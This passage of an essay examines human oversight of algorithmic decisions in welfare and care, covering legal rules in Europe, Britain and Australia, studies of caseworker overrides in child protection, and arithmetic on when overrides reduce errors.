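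Claimants may also want to know who is responsible when a decision is wrong. Schmitz and Bryson argue that the AI system can't be responsible, because nobody can guarantee that a system minds being punished, or even stays the same system over time. They compare AI to an office hierarchy or a written procedure, which affects what officials do but can't be blamed for it. They want a clear line of human accountability for every decision that AI affects, and staff who can check whether its results are correct and appropriate.

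A person can answer for a decision without having made it, as government ministers do for thousands of letters they have never read. But someone must be able to find out what went wrong and put it right. An official who has to approve 300 results a day can do neither, and her signature mostly protects her managers. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) criticises policies that rely on such oversight.

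### When two cases only look alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) deny that models are consistent in the way that justice requires, although consistency is supposed to be a strength of models. Their example is a mortgage lender whose model accurately predicts who will fail to repay. A single mother has gaps in her employment because there was no affordable childcare near her home or work. A couple live in a district with poor schools and a polluting road, which lenders used to avoid because of the race of its residents. The model treats these applicants the same as another who is equally likely to default but has had none of these disadvantages.

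The argument starts from the old principle that justice requires treating like cases alike. Whether two cases are alike depends partly on why the people are in their position. A predictive model compares people's features but does not account for how unjust institutions produced those features. In an unjust society, it will therefore treat people as alike when they aren't.

Removing race and sex from the data doesn't help, because other facts carry the same information. Even a neighbourhood's average temperature can indicate race, since the American districts that lenders avoided now tend to have more paving and fewer trees, which makes them hotter. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think that leaving out such characteristics can make things worse by hiding how much past injustice affects the results. They also doubt that the usual measures of fairness solve the problem, because someone still has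 to decide which groups to compare. For example, the disadvantages of Black women aren't simply those of Black men added to those of white women.

They want officials to look into a person's circumstances before accepting what the model implies about her. An official should ask whether there are options besides approving or refusing the claim, and whether a refusal would hurt this person more than others with the same score. If he is unsure how far injustice has affected her score, he should give her the benefit of the doubt while he finds out more.

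In welfare, how much this matters depends on what the agency is deciding. Suppose two people need help washing after a stroke, one after decades of poverty and the other with no such history. Most people would want the council to give them the same help, and would find it odd to ask whose stroke was more unjust. Fraud scores are different. If landlords turn migrants away, migrants may move often and share crowded flats, and a model may learn to treat both as signs of fraud. The prediction could be accurate and still add an investigation to the trouble these people already had finding somewhere to live.

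It's less clear that the remedy has to be a person looking at each case. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach say that people in unjust societies are more likely to have biases that match the injustice than biases that oppose it. They use this as a reason for officials to slow down, but it's also a reason to doubt that officials will correct the model. A council could instead raise the threshold for claims where crowding explains most of the score, and the rule would then apply to everyone in that position. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also believe that only humans can do the necessary moral thinking until trustworthy general AI exists, which in 2021 they considered a distant prospect. That part of the objection is therefore about performance. People have to make the political choice of which disadvantages should count, but they can make it when they design the system.

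### A right to a good machine instead

Huq thinks claimants would be better off with a right to what he calls a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the model must avoid flawed training data and meet its industry's usual standards, and it should also respect due process, privacy and equality. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing help because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, who reports that the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it.

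Huq questions the seemingly natural conclusion that everyone should have such an official, arguing that every system makes mistakes, including criminal trials, and that the right question is whether the system that judged Taylor was a bad one. Adding people may make it worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, and the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. People who appeal also don't always have a good case. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents getting their children's deservedly low grades raised by fallible human reviewers.

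Suppose a model refuses 1,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly. Thirty of the people wrongly refused ask for a human decision, as do 170 of those correctly refused. The officials reverse 24 of the 30 wrongful refusals and 34 of the 170 correct ones. Errors rise from 60 to 60 − 24 + 34 = 70, so human review has made the system less accurate, as Huq warned. But it has also replaced 24 wrongful refusals with 34 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful payment, review has done more good than harm. A wrongful refusal is likely to be much worse than that for someone who may lose her home.

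Huq also argues that a claimant often has nothing useful to add, because the law lists the facts that matter and the model already has them. Taylor's case is a good counterexample, because even if the rule was clear, the information about her was wrong, and she was well placed to say so.

An important advantage of his proposal is that a right to a good system could help even people who never complain, while a right to a human decision helps people one at a time, and only if they use it. But a claimant can't tell from the refusal of her own claim whether the model is any good, so someone would have to test it on many claims and be able to take the agency to court. And meeting industry standards doesn't guarantee much if typical models are as inaccurate as the ones described earlier.

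Claimants could have both rights, and Huq's own limits on automation leave plenty for people to do. He doesn't think machines should make decisions that have an ethical component, or ones for which there is nothing sensible to predict. A person would therefore still decide whether choir practice is a need. Solove and Matsumi (2024) go further, and warn that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which can change the decision itself. A council that sets out to decide how much help a woman needs may end up counting the tasks she can't do. They also say that algorithms can't yet handle the emotional and moral side of decisions about people, and might never be able to.

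### What people think is fair

In three experiments, Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's reducing a human being to a percentage'*, showed participants automated decisions with different styles of explanation. Participants objected that the decisions were arbitrary and undignified, and that they generalised. The style of explanation mattered mainly when the same person saw several styles. Otherwise, the kind of decision mattered more. When participants considered that a computer had made the decision, some of these worries grew and others eased.

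"Having Your Day in Robot Court" (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and an understandable decision. The gap seemed to come more from doubts about how accurate and thorough the AI would be than from a feeling that it couldn't listen.

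In a 2025 study, Mengchen Dong, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan asked more than 3,000 people in Britain and the United States whether AI should decide benefit claims if it would be faster but make more mistakes. Claimants were less willing to accept this than other people, who overestimated claimants' willingness even when the researchers paid them for guessing correctly. This gives some support to Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, since people who hadn't been in the claimants' position misjudged it. It also means an agency can't rely on a general opinion poll to find out what claimants would accept.

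Claimants' reactions to a procedure don't establish what they are owed. A man who needs the money by Friday may accept almost any procedure, even an unfair one. People may also reject a good system because they wrongly believe it's inaccurate. If a hearing is meant to treat claimants with respect, it matters what they find disrespectful. But their opinions are much weaker evidence about whether a model makes fewer mistakes.

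### The law in Europe and Britain

The best-known legal version of the idea is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. The exception that matters most for benefits lets national law authorise automation with suitable safeguards. Germany, for example, allows fully automated benefit decisions when nothing about the case calls for an official. The regulation also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, there is no guidance on how good the human review has to be.

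In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. Article 22 may therefore still apply to a welfare agency that has an official sign whatever the model recommends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article to list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

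Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in early 2026. Organisations may now fully automate most important decisions, but they must tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so the reform makes it easier to automate Child Benefit than PIP.

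Both laws therefore allow a model to decide a claim first and a person to review it afterwards. Neither gives claimants the right that the New Yorkers won in 1970 to keep being paid while they wait for that review.

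## How far caseworkers should be able to overrule the score

European and British law both let a person step in after many automated decisions, but neither specifies how much that person may change or whether they should see the model's result before forming their own view. A council that uses a model to set hours of home care has at least five options.

### Five arrangements

Under full automation, a claimant whose answers add up to eight hours of care a week gets eight hours. Claimants who give the same answers get the same award within minutes, and winning over the assessor doesn't help. Australia chose this arrangement for aged care. The council could still allow appeals to correct mistakes, but a claimant who should have had 14 hours would get only eight until she won her appeal.

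The council could instead automate ordinary claims and refer unusual ones to a caseworker. She would then work on the claims the model is most likely to get wrong, but someone has to recognise which claims are unusual. Software can refer a claim when the model's prediction is uncertain, but the prediction may seem certain only because the form left out something important, so claimants and assessors also need a way to ask for a referral.

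A third option is to show the caseworker the score on every claim and let her override it. According to Green, a person already has the final say in most high-stakes public uses of algorithms. Starting from a score saves the caseworker time, and she can still take any circumstance into account. The risk is that she accepts the score without looking further.

To avoid that, the council could have the caseworker decide first and look at the score afterwards. If the two disagree, she thinks again or asks a colleague. The council gets two separate assessments and a record of how they compare, but the model saves no work because she still has to assess every claim in full. DWP goes further with its Advances model by never showing the score to the employee who decides.

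Finally, the council could do without a score. That makes sense if it can't say what the score should measure, or if it gets too few claims to build and test a model properly. Claimants then depend on caseworkers who, like the American disability examiners, may reach very different decisions on similar claims.

### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose the model is wrong in a share e of cases. Caseworkers correct a share r of its errors, but they also spoil a share s of its correct results. Overrides reduce the number of errors only if:

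r × e > s × (1 − e)

Take 1,000 claims, with caseworkers who correct 40% of the model's errors and spoil 3% of its correct results.

| | Model wrong in 10% of claims | Model wrong in 5% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before overrides | 100 | 50 |
| Errors that caseworkers correct | 40 | 20 |
| New errors that caseworkers make | 27 | about 28 |
| Errors after overrides | 87 | about 58 |

The caseworkers are equally good in both columns, but with the better model, they have fewer errors to find and more correct results to spoil. They do more good than harm only if the model's error rate is above s/(r + s), which is about 7% here. So an agency that improves its model can make overrides harmful overall without noticing, because the number of overrides, 67 in one case and about 48 in the other, doesn't show whether they help.

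This count treats all errors as equally serious. Suppose that 10 of the better model's 50 errors leave someone unable to wash or get out of bed, and that each of these does ten times as much harm as one of the other 40. The total harm is then 10 × 10 + 40 = 140. If the 20 errors that caseworkers correct include eight of the serious ones, the remaining harm is 2 × 10 + 28 = 48. The 28 errors that caseworkers introduce, if all minor, raise it to 76. Harm therefore falls by nearly half even though the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. If caseworkers corrected only minor errors, harm would rise to 148.

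Caseworkers might well be better at spotting serious errors, because it's hard to miss that a woman who can't stand up has been given two hours of care a week. But some of their own errors will be serious too. With a 5% error rate, overrides reduce harm only if the errors they correct are, on average, more than about 1.4 times as bad as the ones they introduce.

The same numbers support referring only unusual claims to caseworkers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are unusual and contain 40 of the model's 50 errors. If caseworkers may override only those 200, they correct 16 errors and make about five, which leaves about 39 errors in total. In the other 800 claims, they would have corrected four errors and made about 24. The gain depends on choosing the right claims. If the council referred 200 at random, errors would rise to about 52.

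Even if a council caps overrides, caseworkers can still move results away from the policy's goals. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, with employment services in mind. Suppose 1,000 jobseekers compete for 100 training places and the council caps overrides at 5% of recommendations, which allows 50 changes. Giving one person a place and taking it from another uses two changes, so caseworkers could reassign 25 places. If the council meant the places for parents returning to work and the caseworkers prefer young men, a quarter of the places could go to the wrong people. Tschiatschek and colleagues point out that caseworkers often don't know what the policy is trying to achieve, and the council could at least tell them.

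### Can people do the oversight?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely. In most of the research Green reviewed, people couldn't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, though all 41 documents were based on the assumption that they could.

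Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine and look less hard at everything else. An official may miss an obvious problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow a wrong recommendation when the evidence against it is in the file. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as the matches actually were. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In some experiments, explaining the software's recommendations made the bias worse by leading people to trust wrong recommendations more. People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, especially after seeing the software get something wrong.

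Green thinks it is close to impossible for caseworkers to judge when to overrule the score. An agency buys a model because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves.

Much of this research is old, and many of the experiments used members of the public judging simplified cases, so it can't establish how well a trained caseworker would supervise a current language model. She might do worse, because a language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

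Green also objects that requiring human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the people who use it. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of its algorithm for jobseekers, but when critics pointed to its limitations, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion". In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the software all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

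Some regulators have also warned that if officials hardly ever disagree with a model, the decision is really automated. This is a reasonable concern when officials approve the model's output without checking it. But officials should rarely disagree with a very good model, and pressing them to do so more often could easily add errors.

Green thinks an agency that doesn't trust a model without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. If the model leaves out something that matters, the agency should add it. This advice is right for common faults but too strict for rare ones, since a model that handles 990 of 1,000 claims well may still be worth keeping if a person can deal with the other ten.

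He proposes making what he calls institutional oversight the main safeguard, instead of human oversight. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits a decision before using it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well tested the algorithm is. A thoroughly tested algorithm could largely take over a decision that needs little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the algorithm could help only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

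Before relying on overrides, an agency would also have to show that they work, through experiments with members of the public and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. Officials never offered Amsterdam's council a vote on Smart Check, but a rule like Cambridge's would have required one.

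A weakness of the proposal is that it puts the burden of proof on the algorithm and not on the existing process. An agency whose caseworkers decide badly could carry on without showing that they do better than a model would. Green says that rejecting an algorithm needn't mean keeping things as they are, but his procedure doesn't require the agency to look for something better.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

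Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to investigate reported families. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the family's past dealings with public services. If the model puts a child in its highest risk category, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

After the launch, the county discovered that a fault had been giving the model some wrong data, such as zeros where the records had other values, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

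The workers clearly paid attention to the tool, since they investigated 71% of the cases that belonged in the highest category after it arrived, up from 58% before. But they didn't follow it blindly. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. The investigators who visited these families seem to have agreed with the workers, since they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low and only 15% of the others.

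The workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate a family with an inflated score only when that score was near the top of the scale. In fraud detection, missing an inflated score is the more worrying mistake, because investigators then pursue an honest claimant.

The study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the model would have produced with the right data, and the workers could look up much of that data in the county's records. So De-Arteaga and colleagues showed that people can notice when a model has broken down, but not that people know better than a model that is working properly. They also point out that these workers had learned the job before the score existed, and wonder whether new staff would do as well.

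*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions in the same county with what the tool would have decided alone. The county then sent the researchers better data, and they published corrected results in an *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). If the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. They may have narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. In GroupLens' blog post about the study (2022), one worker explains that a prison sentence ten years ago has "nothing to do with what's going on today".

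The hypothetical rule would have led to investigations of 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated, and a stricter rule would have produced a smaller gap. But even the tool's highest category, which covered about a quarter of children, included 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, so the threshold probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the corrected data, the gap was already 7.8 points before the county introduced the tool. The workers seem to have stopped the tool from making the gap much wider, but they hardly reduced the existing gap.

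The correction changed the results on accuracy more. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the workers, by 51.0% to 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the workers were right slightly more often, by 50.4% to 48.4%, and the researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way. Both were judged against the outcomes the tool was built to predict. That is a questionable test, because an investigation can change what happens to a child and the workers weren't trying to predict the same thing as the tool.

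### A field experiment in Colorado

The strongest recent evidence is a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, reported in Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2025, revised February 2026). Teams of about five social workers there decide which reported families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for some families, chosen at random, and not for the rest. The score estimated the chance that the county would take a child into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children, and Grimon and Mills used hospital records to find out what happened to them.

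Children whose families the teams could look up had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. The evidence was slightly stronger for an index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect.

The teams achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often when they had the score, and almost all the benefit came from complicated cases. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate more on the new report. The researchers can't rule out that a simple reminder to consider the family's history would have had some of the same effect.

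The trial shows that a score can help teams decide cases, but it didn't directly test whether teams do better than the score alone, because the law requires an investigation after some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, they found it would have done no better than the teams with the tool, unless investigations were implausibly effective. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did.

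The results on race are much less certain. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child, and with the score the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. An earlier version of the paper also reported strong evidence that the tool narrowed health gaps between groups. Grimon and Mills found that a software problem had produced that result, and they now say the narrowing could be due to chance.

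One important difference between a benefits office and this county is that benefits caseworkers usually decide alone. The Colorado teams had to agree on each decision, so a worker who wanted to follow the score without thinking had to persuade four colleagues.

### Following advice about some people more than others

An official might follow a score when it confirms what she already believes about a group and question it when it doesn't. Researchers call this selective adherence. It could make decisions unfair even if the model passed every bias test, because she would correct the model's mistakes for some people but not others.

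In experiments reported in *Human AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted a stereotype, such as a poor rating for a teacher from an ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so replacing the model with a senior colleague wouldn't solve the problem.

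When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, they didn't find selective adherence. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just become a major public issue, and they suggest it had made officials more alert to discrimination. That's plausible, but they didn't test it, and civil servants may differ from the earlier participants. If the explanation is right, officials may become less alert as people forget the scandal. An agency can check its own staff by comparing how often they override the same score for different groups.

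### What a caseworker needs

A right to override the score does little if caseworkers don't have time to review the claims. An official who has to approve 300 results in a seven-hour day has 84 seconds for each. In Colorado, the benefits were concentrated in cases that the team discussed for at least 15 minutes, and at that pace the official could review at most 28 results a day. An agency would need more than ten times as many staff to review all 300 that carefully, which is another reason to refer only some of the claims.

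Caseworkers may also have to spend time making the system work. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) spent eight months at a child welfare agency in the American Midwest, sitting in on 55 meetings and interviewing 20 people about four algorithms in daily use. They concluded that such tools should support caseworkers' judgement and that relying on them too heavily can damage it. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, based on two years of fieldwork, Saxena and Guha (2023) describe how caseworkers get no extra time or money for "repair work", which means sorting out the disruption that algorithms cause. One simple tool did lead to better results for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the support it needed.

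A caseworker also needs information the model lacks. If she has only the same 15 facts, her forecasts will be worse than the model's on average. The Colorado teams had read the new allegation, which the model never used, and the Allegheny workers could see records that the fault had garbled. Grimon and Mills suggest that people may work better with a model that uses limited information, because they know what is left for them to judge. But it would be hard to justify withholding a claimant's letter from a language model that could make good use of it, just to leave the caseworker something to judge. Once a model can read the whole file, the caseworker's advantage is mostly what she can find out by phoning or visiting the claimant.

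She must also be able to disagree with the score without being penalised for it. If she follows a score that turns out to be wrong, she can blame the model, but if she overrides it and gets the claim wrong, the mistake is hers alone. An agency can reduce this pressure by judging an override on what she knew when she made it, and by not setting a target for how often she should agree. It should also check whether its rules make overrides easier in one direction than the other. Allegheny's workers needed approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one. A benefits agency could do the reverse by letting caseworkers override alone in the claimant's favour, but requiring a colleague's agreement to refuse a claimant whose score supported payment. That would prevent some wrongful refusals but lead to some wrongful payments.

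Finally, the caseworker should record her reasons for overruling the score, ideally by naming the fact that the model missed. If only overrides need a written reason, caseworkers can save time by agreeing with the score, so the agency should also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements. Experienced officials can then re-examine some claims of both kinds blind, to estimate how many errors caseworkers correct and how many they introduce. Reliable estimates need many claims. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 claims contains only about 50 of its errors, so an estimate that caseworkers correct 40% of them could easily be off by 14 percentage points in either direction.

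Caseworkers' reasons for overruling the score are useful much sooner than the statistics. If caseworkers keep adding hours of care because a relative who used to help the claimant has fallen ill, the council can add a question about that to the form.

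## What happened where the power to overrule was removed

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person under its Support at Home programme, and assessors who disagree with the result can't change it. The algorithm is part of a long questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT).

An assessor visits or phones the applicant and works through the questions, which can take up to three hours if her needs are complex. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work* lists 13 sections, on subjects such as health, social support and the home, with 11 established clinical tests built in. The algorithm then sets her funding level. It starts with what she can do for herself, takes account of how far her needs are already met, and adjusts for complications that make her harder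 to support than other people in a similar position. A separate algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits.

The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls this a rules-based algorithm, which is mostly right. The law sets out the first two layers but not the third layer's regression equations, which are formulas fitted to data. An official explained this in an email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law.

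The software still has an override button. Assessors can use it to recommend something other than ongoing home support, such as end-of-life care or a place in a care home, but not to change someone's level of home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The papers include the department's talking points for explaining this to assessment organisations on the eve of the launch and warning them that it would monitor how often their staff used the button. There is no exception for First Nations people, though the department suggested that assessors consider using culturally appropriate tests.

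Formally, a human official called a delegate still makes each decision. At a Senate hearing described in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, and Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that delegates check that assessors have filled in the tool properly. Assessors can also write notes. The algorithm doesn't use them, but they help the assessor draw up a support plan once the funding level is fixed. If an assessor learns that a woman's daughter is about to move abroad and none of the questions covers it, the assessor can mention it in the plan, but it won't increase the woman's budget.

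### The case for a binding result

Greg Pugh, another department official, told the senators that under the old system people with similar needs got very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level, but as many as 60% in some parts of the country. People had also built up $4 billion in unspent funds, which Pugh took as a sign that some had been given more than they needed. The department argued that a standard method was a fairer way to share the limited money for aged care.

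American disability examiners disagreed a great deal about similar claims, and Australian assessors probably did too. The department's figures also suggest a problem with the old system, but they don't show how big it was. Differences between regions can reflect differences in need, and people may leave money unspent because they can't find a provider or are saving it for when they get worse.

The override also affects how many people the budget can cover. Suppose packages cost an average of $25,000 a year, and assessors raise one in ten of them by $10,000. The average cost rises to $26,000, so a fixed budget pays for nearly 4% fewer people. The people who lose out are further down the waiting list, and the assessor never meets them. If the tool gave too little to the people whose packages were raised, the increases are still a better use of the money, but an assessor who feels sorry for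 the person in front of her isn't well placed to judge that.

The department's evidence that the algorithm works is weaker. It told assessors that the algorithm was "built on data from over 22,000 assessments", which came from a three-month trial in 2023. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, and their report is among the released papers. They mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding decisions. Their review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace the human. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it affect anyone's funding, and understood that the department would test the model substantially before deciding how much responsibility to leave with people.

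The government seems to have decided before it had the results of any such test. Pugh and Atkinson told the hearing that the government had chosen to remove the override in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early guidance had nevertheless promised assessors an override, and that officials admitted the algorithm had never been trialled before the launch. The 22,000 trial assessments had tested only the questions and an earlier version of the tool. Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that officials also revealed they had consulted nobody on the final algorithm.

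Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the model was trained on experts' estimates of how much support people would need, and experts can disagree. No study has tested how well its results predict the services people go on to use or how they fare. The article also argues that the 11 clinical tests each have some error, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them. They might, but errors in separate tests can also partly cancel out, and the lack of any study of outcomes is a bigger problem.

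### Complaints, votes and an investigation

By February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan was asking in Parliament whether the reforms were just "robo aged care". HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) describes how the minister, Sam Rae, defended the tool. Rae has since rejected comparisons with Robodebt. He has a point, because Robodebt used average income in place of actual income and had no legal basis, while the new law requires officials to follow the algorithm.

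Older people have 28 days to ask the department for an internal review of a decision. Liao reports 989 requests between November and early June, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25, or about ten times as many per month. Some of the increase may come from mistakes that assessors would previously have corrected by overriding the result, before anyone needed to complain.

The department had finished 606 of these reviews by early June. It changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. The department therefore changed 59% of the decisions it either changed or upheld. People with good cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it, so this isn't the tool's error rate. The legal criteria for each funding level presumably bind the reviewer as well. If so, most of the changes probably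 came from correcting the answers that assessors had entered, and the figure may not be evidence against the algorithm.

Other evidence of mistakes is also hard to interpret. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, collected more than 150 examples of wrong results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers see many older people and can recognise a bad result, but they also earn more when clients have bigger budgets. Rae has said that assessors completed around 250,000 assessments in the first half of 2026, so 150 bad results could come from a very good tool or a very poor one.

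The clearest failure involved motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgently people with the disease needed help, and on 3 June the government announced a separate priority route for them. That route doesn't help people with rarer illnesses that progress just as fast.

On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to let assessors overrule the tool when they thought it had underestimated someone's needs or priority. The bill would also have made decision notices explain how the tool was used, and let anyone assessed since November ask for a reassessment. That morning the government had promised human intervention in "outlier" cases. The Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill, dismissed this concession as minor in *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The House of Representatives later rejected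 the bill. In August the Senate backed a motion to abolish the tool, but the motion is not binding (Aged Care Insite, *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*).

The government instead offered an escalation route for complex cases. As Liao describes it, assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. Changing the inputs would help if an answer was wrong or incomplete, but not if every answer was correct and the formula didn't allow for the person's circumstances. People in that second situation are the most likely to need an exception.

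The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had announced an inquiry in April and reported on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises the findings. The Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably and hadn't adequately explained how answers led to results. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the Robodebt inquiry. The first was to explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the rules and algorithms behind them and give people a way to seek review. The second was to have a body that monitors and audits such decisions.

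The Ombudsman wrote that without more openness, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in the internal email about the equations that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both could be right, because the formulas are simple enough for an expert to follow but the department hadn't published them all. It released information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure whether experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

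The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or count how many people received wrong ones. The report supports criticism of how the department runs and explains the system, but it can't show whether the algorithm makes worse decisions than assessors did. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process.

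A Senate committee's interim report in November also called for an immediate change in the law to restore the override. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays and pushing older people into hospital. The scoring can't be responsible for all of the delay, because about 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, before the algorithm's results became binding. They had been waiting an average of 53.5 days, according to the Australian National Audit Office. Giving someone the wrong priority makes their wait worse, but correcting the order wouldn't shorten the queue.

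The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to be published in the first half of 2027.

### If the tool turned out to be accurate

If the independent review finds that the tool agrees with careful clinical examination in 98% of cases, and that most of the remaining errors are small, that would answer both the complaints about people with motor neurone disease and the general charge of underassessment. Palliative Care Australia's complaint that the tool doesn't specifically assess palliative needs would also matter less, unless those needs were concentrated in the other 2%.

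Secrecy would still be a problem. However likely a decision is to be right, a woman placed at level 4 can't check it if nobody will tell her which answers put her there. The government could fix this by explaining decisions better, without restoring the override.

Pocock's complaint would also still apply. The delegate is the decision-maker in law but can decide only whether the form is accurate. That could mislead older people into thinking a professional had weighed their case. The government could be more honest by telling them that a formula set their funding and a person checked the answers.

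David Batt, an MP who supports the override bill, objected more broadly that decisions about aged care "belong to the human, not the computer". But people chose the questions, the formula and the budget. British officials who decide PIP claims can't override the points either. If a claimant scores 7, too few to qualify, her case manager can't pay her even if that seems harsh. The case manager can, however, decide which description fits the claimant, knowing how many points each one carries.

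Australian assessors also exercise judgement when they answer the questions, so removing the override didn't remove all discretion. But an assessor who doesn't know the third layer's equations can't tell how much each answer matters, and so which answers need the most care. Publishing the equations would help her, but it would also make it easier to choose answers that produce the level she wants, much as Colorado's caseworkers entered false data to get round their computer. The department could check for this by having a second assessor repeat a sample of assessments.

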